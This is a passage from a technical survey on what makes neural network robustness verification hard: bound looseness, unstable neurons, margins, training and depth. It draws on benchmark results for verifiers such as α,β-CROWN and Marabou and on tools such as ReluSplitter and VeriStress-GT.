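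Optimising the bounds changes which errors are worth splitting on. α,β-CROWN can adjust the slope of a ReLU's lower line, but the end points of the interval fix the upper line. Li, Song and Li therefore count only upper-line errors when they choose a neuron. On the base network, counting errors in both lines raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on the instances that both versions solved. Total verification time rose from 2,939 to 9,965 seconds. Slope optimisation already reduces the lower-line error with little computation, so splits achieve more when they target the upper-line error, which it cannot reduce.

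### Tightening the bounds once

A verifier can also use an expensive relaxation once, before the first split, and a fast one afterwards. Every later case then starts from the tighter bounds, while the verifier pays for them only once:

total time ≈ time for the initial bounds + number of cases × time per case.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a method, implemented in the verifier Marabou, that computes joint bounds for only two or three unstable neurons from one layer. It picks them using a score adapted from the branching rule in GenBaB. The number of combinations to bound rises from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. Linear programs then use the joint bounds to tighten the intervals of the other neurons. The method repeats this for up to ten rounds. Marabou then uses plain DeepPoly in every later case,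 because repeating the joint step there would take too long.

Shmuel and Katz tested it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. They compared it with ordinary Marabou, which uses DeepPoly from the start, and with a version that computes joint bounds for groups of neurons in every layer. Several of the networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

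| Network | Queries | Solved, DeepPoly only | Solved, a few neurons jointly | Solved, groups in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
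| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The most thorough relaxation solved the fewest queries overall, because computing the initial bounds often used up the whole time limit. A small increase in tightness helped far more, raising the number of queries solved on the 8×100 network from 33 to 98.

The network with products and softmax is an exception. Joint bounds in every layer solved all 36 of its queries in an average of 6,485 seconds, while the partial method solved 29 in an average of 54 seconds. The tighter relaxation can therefore be the right choice when the time limit is long enough.

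Some of the improvement could come from steps other than the joint bounds, because the partial method also adjusts the slopes of the single-neuron bounds and solves linear programs, and the DeepPoly baseline does neither. Ordinary Marabou was faster on several dozen easy queries because DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough and the extra tightening only added time.

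## The case that training and neuron stability matter more than architecture

With plain DeepPoly, Marabou solved about a third of Shmuel and Katz's queries on the 8×100 network and timed out on the rest, although all the queries concerned the same kind of property. Architecture alone cannot explain the difference. A possible explanation is that difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons and the property's margin, and that the weights and the input set determine both.

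Changing only a layer's biases can change how hard it is to verify, even though its architecture stays the same. Suppose each of 100 neurons computes ReLU(x_i + b) from its own input x_i between −1 and 1. If b = 2, every neuron is stable and the layer is linear on the whole input set. If b = 0, every neuron is unstable and branch and bound may have to check up to 2^100 combinations of phases. If b = 0.5, every neuron is also unstable, but they all become stable when the input range is narrowed to [−0.4, 0.4].

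The margin matters even when the unstable neurons stay the same, which is why y < 2.5 was harder to prove than y < 3.5 in the two-neuron example.

### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Two networks with different weights usually compute different functions, so their correct answers and margins also differ, which complicates comparing them. Li and Nguyen avoid this problem in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to make more neurons unstable while keeping its function exactly the same.

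By default, the tool picks neurons that are active on the whole input set. Let z be the input to such a neuron, with computed interval [l, u]. ReluSplitter chooses an offset τ strictly between l and u and replaces the neuron with two others:

a = ReLU(z − τ) and b = ReLU(τ − z).

A third neuron, in a new layer, combines them:

m = ReLU(a − b + τ).

Both a and b are unstable because z − τ can be negative or positive. But a − b always equals z − τ, so m equals ReLU(z), the original output. The tool also scales the inputs of a and b by random factors, which m then cancels.

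In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x1 + x2 + 1, where x1 is between 1 and 4 and x2 is between 1 and 2, so z lies in [3, 7]. With τ = 4.5, the input to a lies in [−1.5, 2.5] and the input to b in [−2.5, 1.5]. Both ranges cross zero, so a and b are unstable. The layer already has two unstable neurons, so a and b bring the total to four. Li and Nguyen count an increase from 2^2 to 2^4 phase combinations, though not all of these can occur, since a and b are never active together.

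The rewriting also loosens linear bounds in verifiers that relax each neuron separately. Such a verifier could previously treat the neuron's output as exactly z. Now it bounds a and b separately. At z = 4.5, the upper line for a allows 0.94 when the true value is 0, so the verifier must allow m to reach 5.44 instead of 4.5. IBP loses nothing, because its intervals for a and b still combine to give [3, 7]. A joint relaxation of a and b could also avoid the loss by keeping the linear relation a − b = z − 4.5.

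Splitting neurons does change the architecture. If the tool splits s neurons in a layer of k, that layer grows to k + s neurons and is followed by a new layer of k, in which most neurons may just pass values on. The example grows from three hidden neurons in one layer to seven in two. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, splitting the first layer gives three layers and between 769 and 1,024 neurons, up from 512. In a convolutional layer, the tool has to split a whole filter, because the filter applies the same weights at every image position. It chooses the τ that makes the most positions unstable.

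To separate the effect of instability from that of size, Li and Nguyen also built a control version of each network. It has the same extra neurons and layer, but neurons a and b compute ReLU(s·z) and ReLU((1 − s)·z) for some s between 0 and 1. Their outputs sum to ReLU(z), and both neurons are stable whenever the original neuron is.

They started from instances that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, rewrote the first ReLU layer, and tripled the time limit. Besides α,β-CROWN and Marabou, they tested NeuralSAT, which adds clause learning from logic solvers to branch and bound, and nnenum, which uses star sets. Oval21 and SRI ResNet consist of convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. In the table, a slowdown of 0 means no change, 1 means twice the original time, and a negative value means the rewritten instance ran faster.

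| Benchmark (instances) | Verifier | Control, mean slowdown | ReluSplitter, mean slowdown | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
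| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| Oval21 (86) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI ResNet (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

On the MNIST networks, the extra size alone changed the mean verification time by at most 58 percent, while the unstable neurons made every verifier at least six times slower on average. This is good evidence that instability makes verification harder, because the function, the input set and the correct answer are the same in both versions.

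The medians are much lower than the means because, as Li and Nguyen explain, fixed overhead such as loading libraries takes up most of the time on easy instances, while harder instances can slow down dramatically. The time limit also hides part of the effect. Across Oval21 and SRI ResNet, 55 rewritten instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only 7 of them were solved with a 20-minute limit.

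The results on SRI ResNet and ACAS Xu do not fit the simple account. On SRI ResNet, the control version already slowed α,β-CROWN by a factor of four on average, so size or structure accounts for about half of the mean slowdown. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN did not slow down, possibly because these networks have only five inputs, which lets a verifier split the input set instead of the neurons.

The 2026 competition included 120 instances from ReluSplitter, some with the original network and some with the rewritten one. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all of them, proving 96 properties and refuting 24. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, also found all 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 properties. Branch and bound can therefore overcome much of this instability when the time limit is long enough.

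### One architecture with different training

If adding unstable neurons makes a network harder to verify, training a network to have fewer should make it easier. Li and Nguyen cite a 2018 paper by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues that builds ReLU stability into training for this purpose, along with later work by Xu and colleagues (2024) and Liu and colleagues (2025). For a neuron with input interval [l, u], the product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so a training loss can include a term that rewards larger values of l·u, which pushes the interval to one side of zero. This makes the network less flexible, because a network whose neurons are all stable on an input set is linear there.

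The CORA benchmark, named after the verifier whose developers proposed it, varies the training of a single architecture. It uses ReLU networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each dataset has one network with standard training, one with IBP training and one with set-based training, which propagates zonotopes through the network. The nine networks share 60 specifications, which gives 180 instances, with about 30 seconds allowed for each.

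Ladner and colleagues list the outcome of each numbered instance but don't name its network. The outcomes follow a pattern that repeats every three instances, most clearly in the first 60. The most likely explanation is that the list cycles through the three trained versions of the network. The table groups the instances by position in that cycle and counts an instance as solved if any verifier solved it.

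| Position in the cycle | Instances 0–59 | Instances 60–119 | Instances 120–179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 refuted, 2 undecided | 20 refuted | 19 refuted, 1 undecided |
| Second | 1 refuted, 19 undecided | 20 refuted | 18 refuted, 2 undecided |
| Third | 20 proved | 20 refuted | 6 proved, 11 refuted, 3 undecided |

If the positions correspond to training methods, the effect is very large. In the first 60 instances, α,β-CROWN typically took about one second to prove an instance in the third position, while the verifiers left 19 of the 20 instances in the second position undecided. All 26 proofs in the whole benchmark are in the third position. The data do not show which training method that position would correspond to.

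Training changes the correct answers as well as the time verifiers need to find them. Most instances in the first position were also quick to solve, but only because the network was not robust and attacks found counterexamples in less than a second. Instances are hard when attacks fail and the bounds are still too loose for a proof. In instances 60 to 119, verifiers refuted every property, so training made no difference to the outcome.

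Training can outweigh the effect of a much larger perturbation. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on every correctly classified image among the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. DiffAI, the certified training method in the table, trains on bounds from an abstract domain.

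| Network | Training | ε | Solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5×100 | standard | 0.026 | 868 of 960 | 31.4 GPU hours |
| Fully connected, 8×100 | standard | 0.026 | 767 of 947 | 41.3 GPU hours |
| Small convolutional | standard | 0.12 | 979 of 980 | 1.3 GPU hours |
| Large convolutional | certified | 0.3 | 918 of 929 | 1.5 GPU hours |

The large convolutional network took about a twentieth of the time of the 5×100 network, although its perturbation was more than ten times larger. Certified training may explain this, because it can make bounds much tighter, but the small convolutional network was just as quick with standard training. The counts also include counterexamples, which are often quick to find at large ε, so the table cannot isolate the effect of training. The deeper of the two fully connected networks left 180 instances unsolved, compared with 92 for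 the shallower one, which is some evidence for the depth explanation because the two have the same width, type of training and ε.

### Width and perturbation size after certified training

Architecture still matters with certified training. A 2026 competition benchmark called Challenging Certified Training contains six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss based on attacks with one based on IBP bounds. The networks use two architectures, a seven-layer network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it. Each network is trained for one dataset and one perturbation size.

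Before the competition, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The results below come from Ladner and colleagues, except for the last column, which divides the number of timeouts by the number of correctly classified images. It leaves out misclassified images because each is its own counterexample and cannot cause a timeout.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts, all images | Timeouts, correctly classified images |
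|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.6% |

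At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider network has more than twice as many timeouts, which supports the architectural explanation. At 8/255, the same change in width makes almost no difference. Width therefore has no fixed effect on difficulty, even with the same dataset, training method and verifier.

Verification also times out less often at the larger perturbation. With fixed weights, a larger input set can only make more neurons unstable, so perturbation size alone would produce the opposite result. But each network here was trained for its own ε, and training for 8/255 probably restricts the weights more strongly, which makes the bounds tighter but lowers the accuracy. Mao and colleagues saw both effects with other certified training methods. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many neurons are unstable in these six networks, so their data cannot confirm that stability explains the fewer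 timeouts.

Timeouts can also make it impossible to say which network is more robust. At 2/255, the narrower CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, which would rise to 72.62 percent if every property that timed out were true. For the wider network, the figures are 60.28 and 74.61 percent. The wider network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

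The competition used 60 instances from these networks and deliberately included many slow ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and refuted 11, while SuperSimple also refuted 11 but proved none. Even after certified training, verifiers could prove these properties only with splitting or tighter bounds than SuperSimple's.

### Predicting which instances will time out

If stability and margin determine difficulty, a verifier should be able to estimate how long an instance will take by measuring them at the start. Kaulen and colleagues tested this on 11 benchmarks with three branch-and-bound verifiers: α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval.

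Kaulen and colleagues' method pauses the verifier every 10 seconds and passes measurements, called features, to a random forest, which classifies the instance by combining the votes of 200 decision trees. The classifier estimates whether the instance will still be unsolved after 600 seconds. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds 99 percent, the method stops the run. They trained a separate classifier for each benchmark, verifier and pause.

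On average, the method recognised 84 percent of timeouts and wrongly gave up on 5 percent of the solvable instances that were still running at the first pause. It cut total running time by 64 percent and lost at most 10 solved instances on any benchmark. For α,β-CROWN, accuracy was at least 97 percent on all but two of the eleven benchmarks. Those two were convolutional MNIST networks on which the verifier had timed out only 11 times and once, too few for the classifier to learn from.

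Kaulen and colleagues then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions, and repeated the experiments with one feature removed at a time.

| Feature | Importance |
|---|---|
| Number of branches, both created and already bounded | high for all three verifiers |
| Current lower bound over the whole search | high for α,β-CROWN |
| Share of branches already proved | high for VeriNet, lower for α,β-CROWN |
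| Depth of the search tree | high for Oval, lower for α,β-CROWN |
| Number of GPU batches and time per batch | high for Oval; time per batch also useful for α,β-CROWN |
| Bounds computed before branching | mainly useful at early pauses |
| Smallest score difference found by an attack | mainly useful at early pauses |
| Score difference on the original image | useful for VeriNet, low for α,β-CROWN |
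| Number of unstable neurons | low for α,β-CROWN and VeriNet |

The last row is evidence against the simplest version of the stability explanation, that the number of unstable neurons predicts difficulty. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this number matters little because it limits only the maximum depth of the search tree, and the verifiers never come close to exploring the full tree in 600 seconds. A count also doesn't reflect that some unstable neurons affect the output bound far more than others.

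The features that describe the margin did better in one setting, the 5×100 and 8×100 networks, where α,β-CROWN spends up to 240 seconds refining its bounds with a mixed-integer solver. The most important features were the initial bounds and the smallest score difference found by an attack, and removing them reduced the number of solved instances.

Predicting the exact running time was harder than predicting a timeout. For α,β-CROWN, the running times predicted after 10 seconds had a rank correlation with the true times of 0.95 on the 5×100 network and 0.93 on the 8×100 network, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order. On most other benchmarks the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that these predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful in practice.

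The experiment also shows that difficulty varies widely even when the network stays the same. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.012, α,β-CROWN solved roughly 180 of 500 instances within 10 seconds and could not solve 307 in 600 seconds, with very few in between. The architecture, weights and perturbation size were identical, so the difference must come from the image and the class that the property rules out.

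For the same reason, the low importance of the number of unstable neurons applies only to comparisons within one network. Each classifier used instances from a single network, where the count may vary little from image to image. The count can differ far more between two networks that were trained differently.

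## Controlled experiments that separate the causes

To test whether depth itself makes verifiers fail, an experiment has to vary depth while keeping bound looseness, neuron stability and the margin fixed. Most comparisons don't do this. Bournez and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the observation that depth dominates the cost of complete verifiers, but deeper networks usually have more neurons and always have different weights.

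### Varying the architecture in combination

*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) introduced GDVB, a program that generates verification benchmarks by changing many features of a network and its property. The paper's first trials, on MNIST networks, each changed one of nine factors. Five concern the architecture and its inputs: the number of neurons, the number of layers, the layer type, the activation function and the number of inputs. The others are the range of input values, the size of the perturbation, the image it is applied to and the learned weights.

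The depth trial timed Planet, an early complete verifier, on networks with 256 neurons spread evenly over one, two or four layers. Verification took longer with more layers. Every network had the same number of ReLUs, and therefore at most 2^256 phase combinations, so the number of ReLUs can't explain the slowdown. But the layers also became narrower, from 256 neurons to 64, and each network had its own trained weights. Without measurements of bound looseness or unstable neurons, the trial can't show why the extra layers slowed Planet down.

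Planet also took longer when the four-layer network grew from 16 to 64 and then 256 neurons. More surprisingly, BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier by Bunel and colleagues, decided more properties on full 28×28 images than on images reduced to 14×14 or 7×7 pixels. Finding a counterexample counts as deciding a property, and counterexamples may have been easier to find in larger images because an attack has more pixels to change. Reluplex showed no such effect.

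When Xu and colleagues trained one architecture ten times from different initial weights, the number of properties that the verifier Planet could decide varied across the ten networks. Changing the architecture also requires retraining, so differences in weights may explain some of the variation in the other trials. For each factor, Xu and colleagues looked for at least one verifier that it affected. They did not rank the factors or test whether they were independent. Their trials therefore show that depth can slow a verifier down, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is compared with that of other factors.

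GDVB itself varies several factors together. It starts from a large seed network and scales its features down. With five or six levels for each of seven factors, a full experiment on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images, would have 112,500 combinations. GDVB instead uses a covering array, a list of combinations in which every pair of levels from two different factors appears at least once. With three factors at 50 or 100 percent of their original values, four networks are enough instead of eight:

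| Network | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each factor takes both of its values at each level of the other factors, so the effects of depth and size are easier to distinguish. GDVB trains each smaller network to imitate the seed network, which keeps the networks' accuracies similar, and repeats the training five times.

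Xu and colleagues generated 44 problems from DAVE-2 and 30 from a convolutional MNIST network, and ran nine verifiers on them with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex performed well on networks with several fully connected layers but poorly on networks with convolutional layers or many neurons, so depth was not its main limit on these problems.

The results also suggest that the depth a verifier can handle depends on its bounding method. The verifier ERAN offers the DeepZ and DeepPoly domains, along with slower versions, RefineZono and RefinePoly, that compute tighter bounds. The refined versions were less effective on problems with more layers. DeepPoly solved an average of 21.0 of the 30 MNIST problems and 18.4 of the 44 DAVE-2 problems, while RefinePoly solved 12.6 and 10.2. The tighter bounds did not make up for the extra computation time, even with a four-hour limit.

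GDVB's successor, *AdaGDVB*, searches for the boundary between networks a verifier can and can't handle. In its tutorial, it varies the number of neurons and the number of fully connected layers, tests nine networks on five images each, and moves the range up or down according to the results. It then repeats the test on a finer grid around the boundary. The full study covered α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Neurify and Marabou and took more than 3,400 verification runs. This design separates layer count from neuron count, but looseness and stability can still change with both.

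In a later dissertation, *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, Xu moved from benchmark generation to neuron stability, which Xu calls the recognised bottleneck. The dissertation describes ways to train networks with fewer unstable neurons and to stabilise more neurons during verification.

### Same architecture, different measurements

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) showed how much we can miss by comparing network architectures. It tested a mixed-integer verifier on MNIST networks with ε = 0.1 and counted a wrong class as eliminated if the verifier could rule it out before the main search.

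| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, mean | Wrong classes eliminated, mean | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional A, trained on a bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 s |
| Convolutional A, trained against attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 s |
| Convolutional B, trained on a bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 s |
| Fully connected B, trained against attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected A, trained on a bound | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.4 s |

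The first two networks have the same architecture, but one took about 39 times as long to verify as the other. The slower one had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, and the verifier could eliminate fewer than half as many classes in advance.

The number of unstable neurons isn't enough to explain verification time either. Convolutional B and fully connected A both had about 300, but A took almost seven times as long to verify despite being about a hundredth of the size. For A, the verifier could not eliminate any class before the search. Five networks are too few to estimate separate effects, but they show that experiments need to measure both stability and the remaining margin.

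### Building instances with known answers

In experiments on hard instances, the correct answer is also often unknown. If every verifier times out and no attack succeeds, the property may be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that is hard to find. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using instances with hidden counterexamples, so the property is known to be false. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds instances whose properties are known to be true. Unlike ReluSplitter, it does not need an existing benchmark to supply the answers.

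VeriStress-GT has nine constructors, each of which builds networks that are robust for a different mathematical reason.

A mixed-integer solver computes the exact radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class predicted by a small network with two hidden layers. The constructor then sets ε to between 50 and 99.99 percent of that radius, so the property holds by a controlled margin.

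The first layer makes the network constant on a box by mapping each input x to t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β), where α lies below the allowed range and β lies above it. Both ReLUs are zero throughout that range, so the next layer always receives t. The constructor can then add any number of layers without changing the answer.

**Mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP).** Each pair of neurons has inputs z1 and z2 that always add to 2γ, where γ is positive. The inputs can't both be negative, so at least one neuron in each pair is always active. The network takes the larger output from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the correct class's score. This score is always at least γ, while every other class scores zero.

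**Input corners.** The wrong classes' scores are sums of ReLUs with non-negative weights, so they are convex and reach their maximum over a box at a corner. The constructor finds this maximum by checking the corners and sets the margin accordingly. The network needs only one hidden layer.

In a **deep contractive** network, each convolutional block multiplies the largest possible change in any coordinate by at most λ < 1. After D blocks, a perturbation of size ε has shrunk to at most λ^D·ε, times a known factor for any layers before the blocks. The constructor makes the margin larger than any effect the remaining perturbation can have.

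In the paired-bias network, two convolutional channels apply the same filter but add different constants, b and c, with b > c. If the filter outputs s, the ReLUs receive s + b and s + c, so ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The correct class's score is the average of these differences plus a positive constant Γ, and every other class's score is zero.

An attention layer lets each part of a sequence take a weighted average of information from all parts. The fixed-order attention constructor ensures that the perturbation can't change which part gets the highest weight, while the dominant-key attention constructor ensures that one part always keeps most of the weight. Both then limit how far the output can move and set a margin larger than that limit.

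The **polynomial** network raises each weighted sum in its single hidden layer to a power. The constructor finds a point on the boundary between two classes, then places the input box so that this point lies a distance δ outside it. It must also check that no other part of the boundary enters the box. In the experiments, it checked this with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, so these labels have weaker support than the others.

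### Five measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues describe each instance by five measures, which they call its difficulty profile. Let μ(x) be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The property is true if μ is positive on the whole input set.

The sampled margin is the smallest μ found among sample points:

M = min μ(x_i).

The true minimum can't be higher than M, but it can be lower.

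The relative IBP gap compares the sampled margin with L, the lower bound that IBP gives for μ:

G = (M − L)/(|M| + η),

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The unstable fraction, U, is the share of nonlinear neurons that are unstable over the input intervals that IBP computes. A smooth neuron counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set amount over its interval.

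The local-region count, A, estimates how many different linear functions describe μ on the input set. The method computes the gradient of μ at each sample, normalises the gradients, rounds them to a grid and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct results. Troxell and colleagues motivate this estimate for smooth networks by proving that the number of linear pieces needed depends on how much the gradient can change over the set.

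The effective gradient dimension averages the following ratio over the samples:

(sum of the absolute gradient entries)² / (sum of the squared gradient entries + η).

It is about 1 if μ depends on one input and about r if it depends equally on r inputs.

The two-neuron network from the first section illustrates all five. Its output y ranges from 0 to 2, but IBP gives an upper bound of 4. For the property y < 2.5, μ is 2.5 − y. The values below assume uniform samples, including at least one with x1 = 1.

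| Measure | y < 3.5 | y < 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled margin | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative IBP gap | 1.33 | 4 |
| Unstable fraction | 1 | 1 |
| Local-region count | log 4 | log 4 |
| Effective gradient dimension | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The relative gap triples even though the IBP bounds have not changed. They are loose by 2 for both properties, but the second property has a smaller margin. The relative gap therefore depends on both looseness and margin, and can isolate looseness only if the experiment keeps the margin fixed.

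### Results for the nine constructors

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table shows how many each verifier proved. "Unsupported" means that the verifier could not process the network's operations.

| Constructor (instances) | Depth | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius (31) | 2 hidden layers | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
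| Constant on a box (5) | 1 to 50 added layers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | unsupported |
| MEAP (14) | depends on the number of pairs | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | unsupported |
| Input corners (22) | 1 hidden layer | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | unsupported |
| Deep contractive (50) | 2 to 10 blocks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases (46) | 1 to 4 layers before the pairs | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Fixed-order attention (17) | attention layer | 17 | 17 | 17 | unsupported | unsupported |
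| Dominant-key attention (18) | attention layer | 18 | 18 | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Polynomial (22) | 1 hidden layer | 16 | 11 | 0 | unsupported | unsupported |

α,β-CROWN left 21 of the 75 exact-radius, corner and polynomial instances unsolved, although these networks have only one or two hidden layers. It solved all 55 instances from the two constructors that produce the deepest networks. In this collection, a rule that predicted timeouts from layer count alone would often be wrong.

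The contractive networks are strong evidence against the claim that depth always makes verification fail. They are weaker evidence about ordinary deep networks, because they are built to prevent the error growth that the depth argument relies on. The absolute weights in each row sum to at most λ, so the IBP box shrinks by at least that factor in every block. If no other layers come before the blocks, plain IBP can prove these properties, apart from rounding errors. The average time still ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT.

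The constant-on-a-box networks isolate depth more completely. Adding up to 50 layers after the constant cannot make the proof harder, because every bound in those layers is exact. The four verifiers that supported the networks took about 4 to 6 seconds on average. There were only five instances, and the result mainly confirms that extra layers add no difficulty when their input does not vary.

### Pairs of neurons that constrain each other

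The MEAP results differ much more between verifiers. PyRAT proved all 14 properties in an average of 21 seconds, and α,β-CROWN proved 13 in an average of 70 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou 2, and both averaged more than 500 seconds including timeouts. nnenum scored zero because of missing support, so its score doesn't show that its bounds were too loose.

A single pair shows why the bounding method matters. Let

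z1 = 0.1 + t and z2 = 0.1 − t, with t between −1 and 1.

The larger of the two ReLU outputs, h1 and h2, is h2 + ReLU(h1 − h2), and its true minimum is 0.1. IBP gives a lower bound of 0, which is just too low to prove that the value is positive. DeepPoly's usual slopes give −0.9 because the final bound depends on only one of the two neurons. With a zonotope, the t terms cancel, so the bound is 0.055, which is enough for a proof.

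Linear bounds can be even tighter if the verifier chooses the slopes well. With lower slopes of 1 for the first two ReLUs and 0.5 for the last, the bound is half of z1 + z2, which is exactly 0.1. α,β-CROWN can search for such slopes, which may have contributed to its high score, but the experiment did not test slope optimisation separately. Computing the minimum over several pairs subtracts more ReLUs, which requires their upper lines, and slope optimisation can't improve those.

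The paired-bias networks have this problem even with one pair. If s is between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, the true difference between the ReLUs is never negative, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of about −0.405. If every pair has the same ranges, the relaxation proves the property for Γ = 0.5 without splitting any neurons. For Γ = 0.1, the verifier has to split some, although the architecture, the intervals and the number of unstable neurons are the same. Earlier layers affect the difficulty by changing the range of s.

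### When unstable neurons matter

Troxell and colleagues use the timeout AUC to test how well each measure separates timeouts from solved instances. This is the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value of the measure than a randomly chosen solved instance. A value of 0.5 means the measure does not help, and a value below 0.5 means that lower values of the measure go with timeouts, as one would expect for the margin. They compute the AUC for each measure separately, so it can't show whether a measure still matters once the others are known.

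When they analysed the two measures together, they found that the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate if the effective gradient dimension was small. By contrast, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that stabilising a single ReLU halves the worst-case number of subproblems.

The two results are compatible, because many unstable neurons may depend on the same input. Suppose 100 neurons compute ReLU(x1 − b_i) with different thresholds b_i inside the range of x1. All 100 are unstable, but their thresholds divide the input range into only 101 pieces, and the effective gradient dimension is at most about 1. If each neuron instead depends on its own input, all 2^100 combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. With thresholds at the midpoints of the input ranges and equal output weights, the effective dimension is then about 50.

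This fits the ReluSplitter results on the five-input ACAS Xu networks and is a reason to measure how many inputs affect the margin as well as how many neurons are unstable.

The corner networks show that an instance can be hard even when its local behaviour appears simple. Their local-region count is zero and their effective dimension is near zero, but verifiers slow down or time out as the relative IBP gap grows. Any gradient large enough to make η negligible has an effective dimension of at least 1, so a value near zero means that the sampled gradients are zero or extremely small. The samples may have missed the steep parts of the function, so these two measures do not prove that the whole function is simple.

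Two existing benchmarks contain similar examples. The last 16 of the 90 instances in MNIST_fc, a benchmark of fully connected networks, had relative IBP gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues identify loose intervals as the likely cause of these instances' difficulty. In Oval21, a benchmark of convolutional networks, instances 10 to 16 had effective dimensions above 1,000, and at most two verifiers certified each of them. Both diagnoses are plausible, but they come from comparing existing instances that also differ in other ways.

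### Varying the margin and curvature at constant depth

A smaller experiment on polynomial networks changes one setting at a time. All the networks have one hidden layer, so depth can't cause any difference between them. Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per setting, with a limit of 300 seconds. Unless the table lists a different value, the network has 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, degree 10 and a boundary distance δ of 0.005.

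| Setting changed | Values | Proved out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 5 at every value |
| Hidden neurons | 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 | 5 at every value |
| Polynomial degree | 2 to 16 | 5 at every value |
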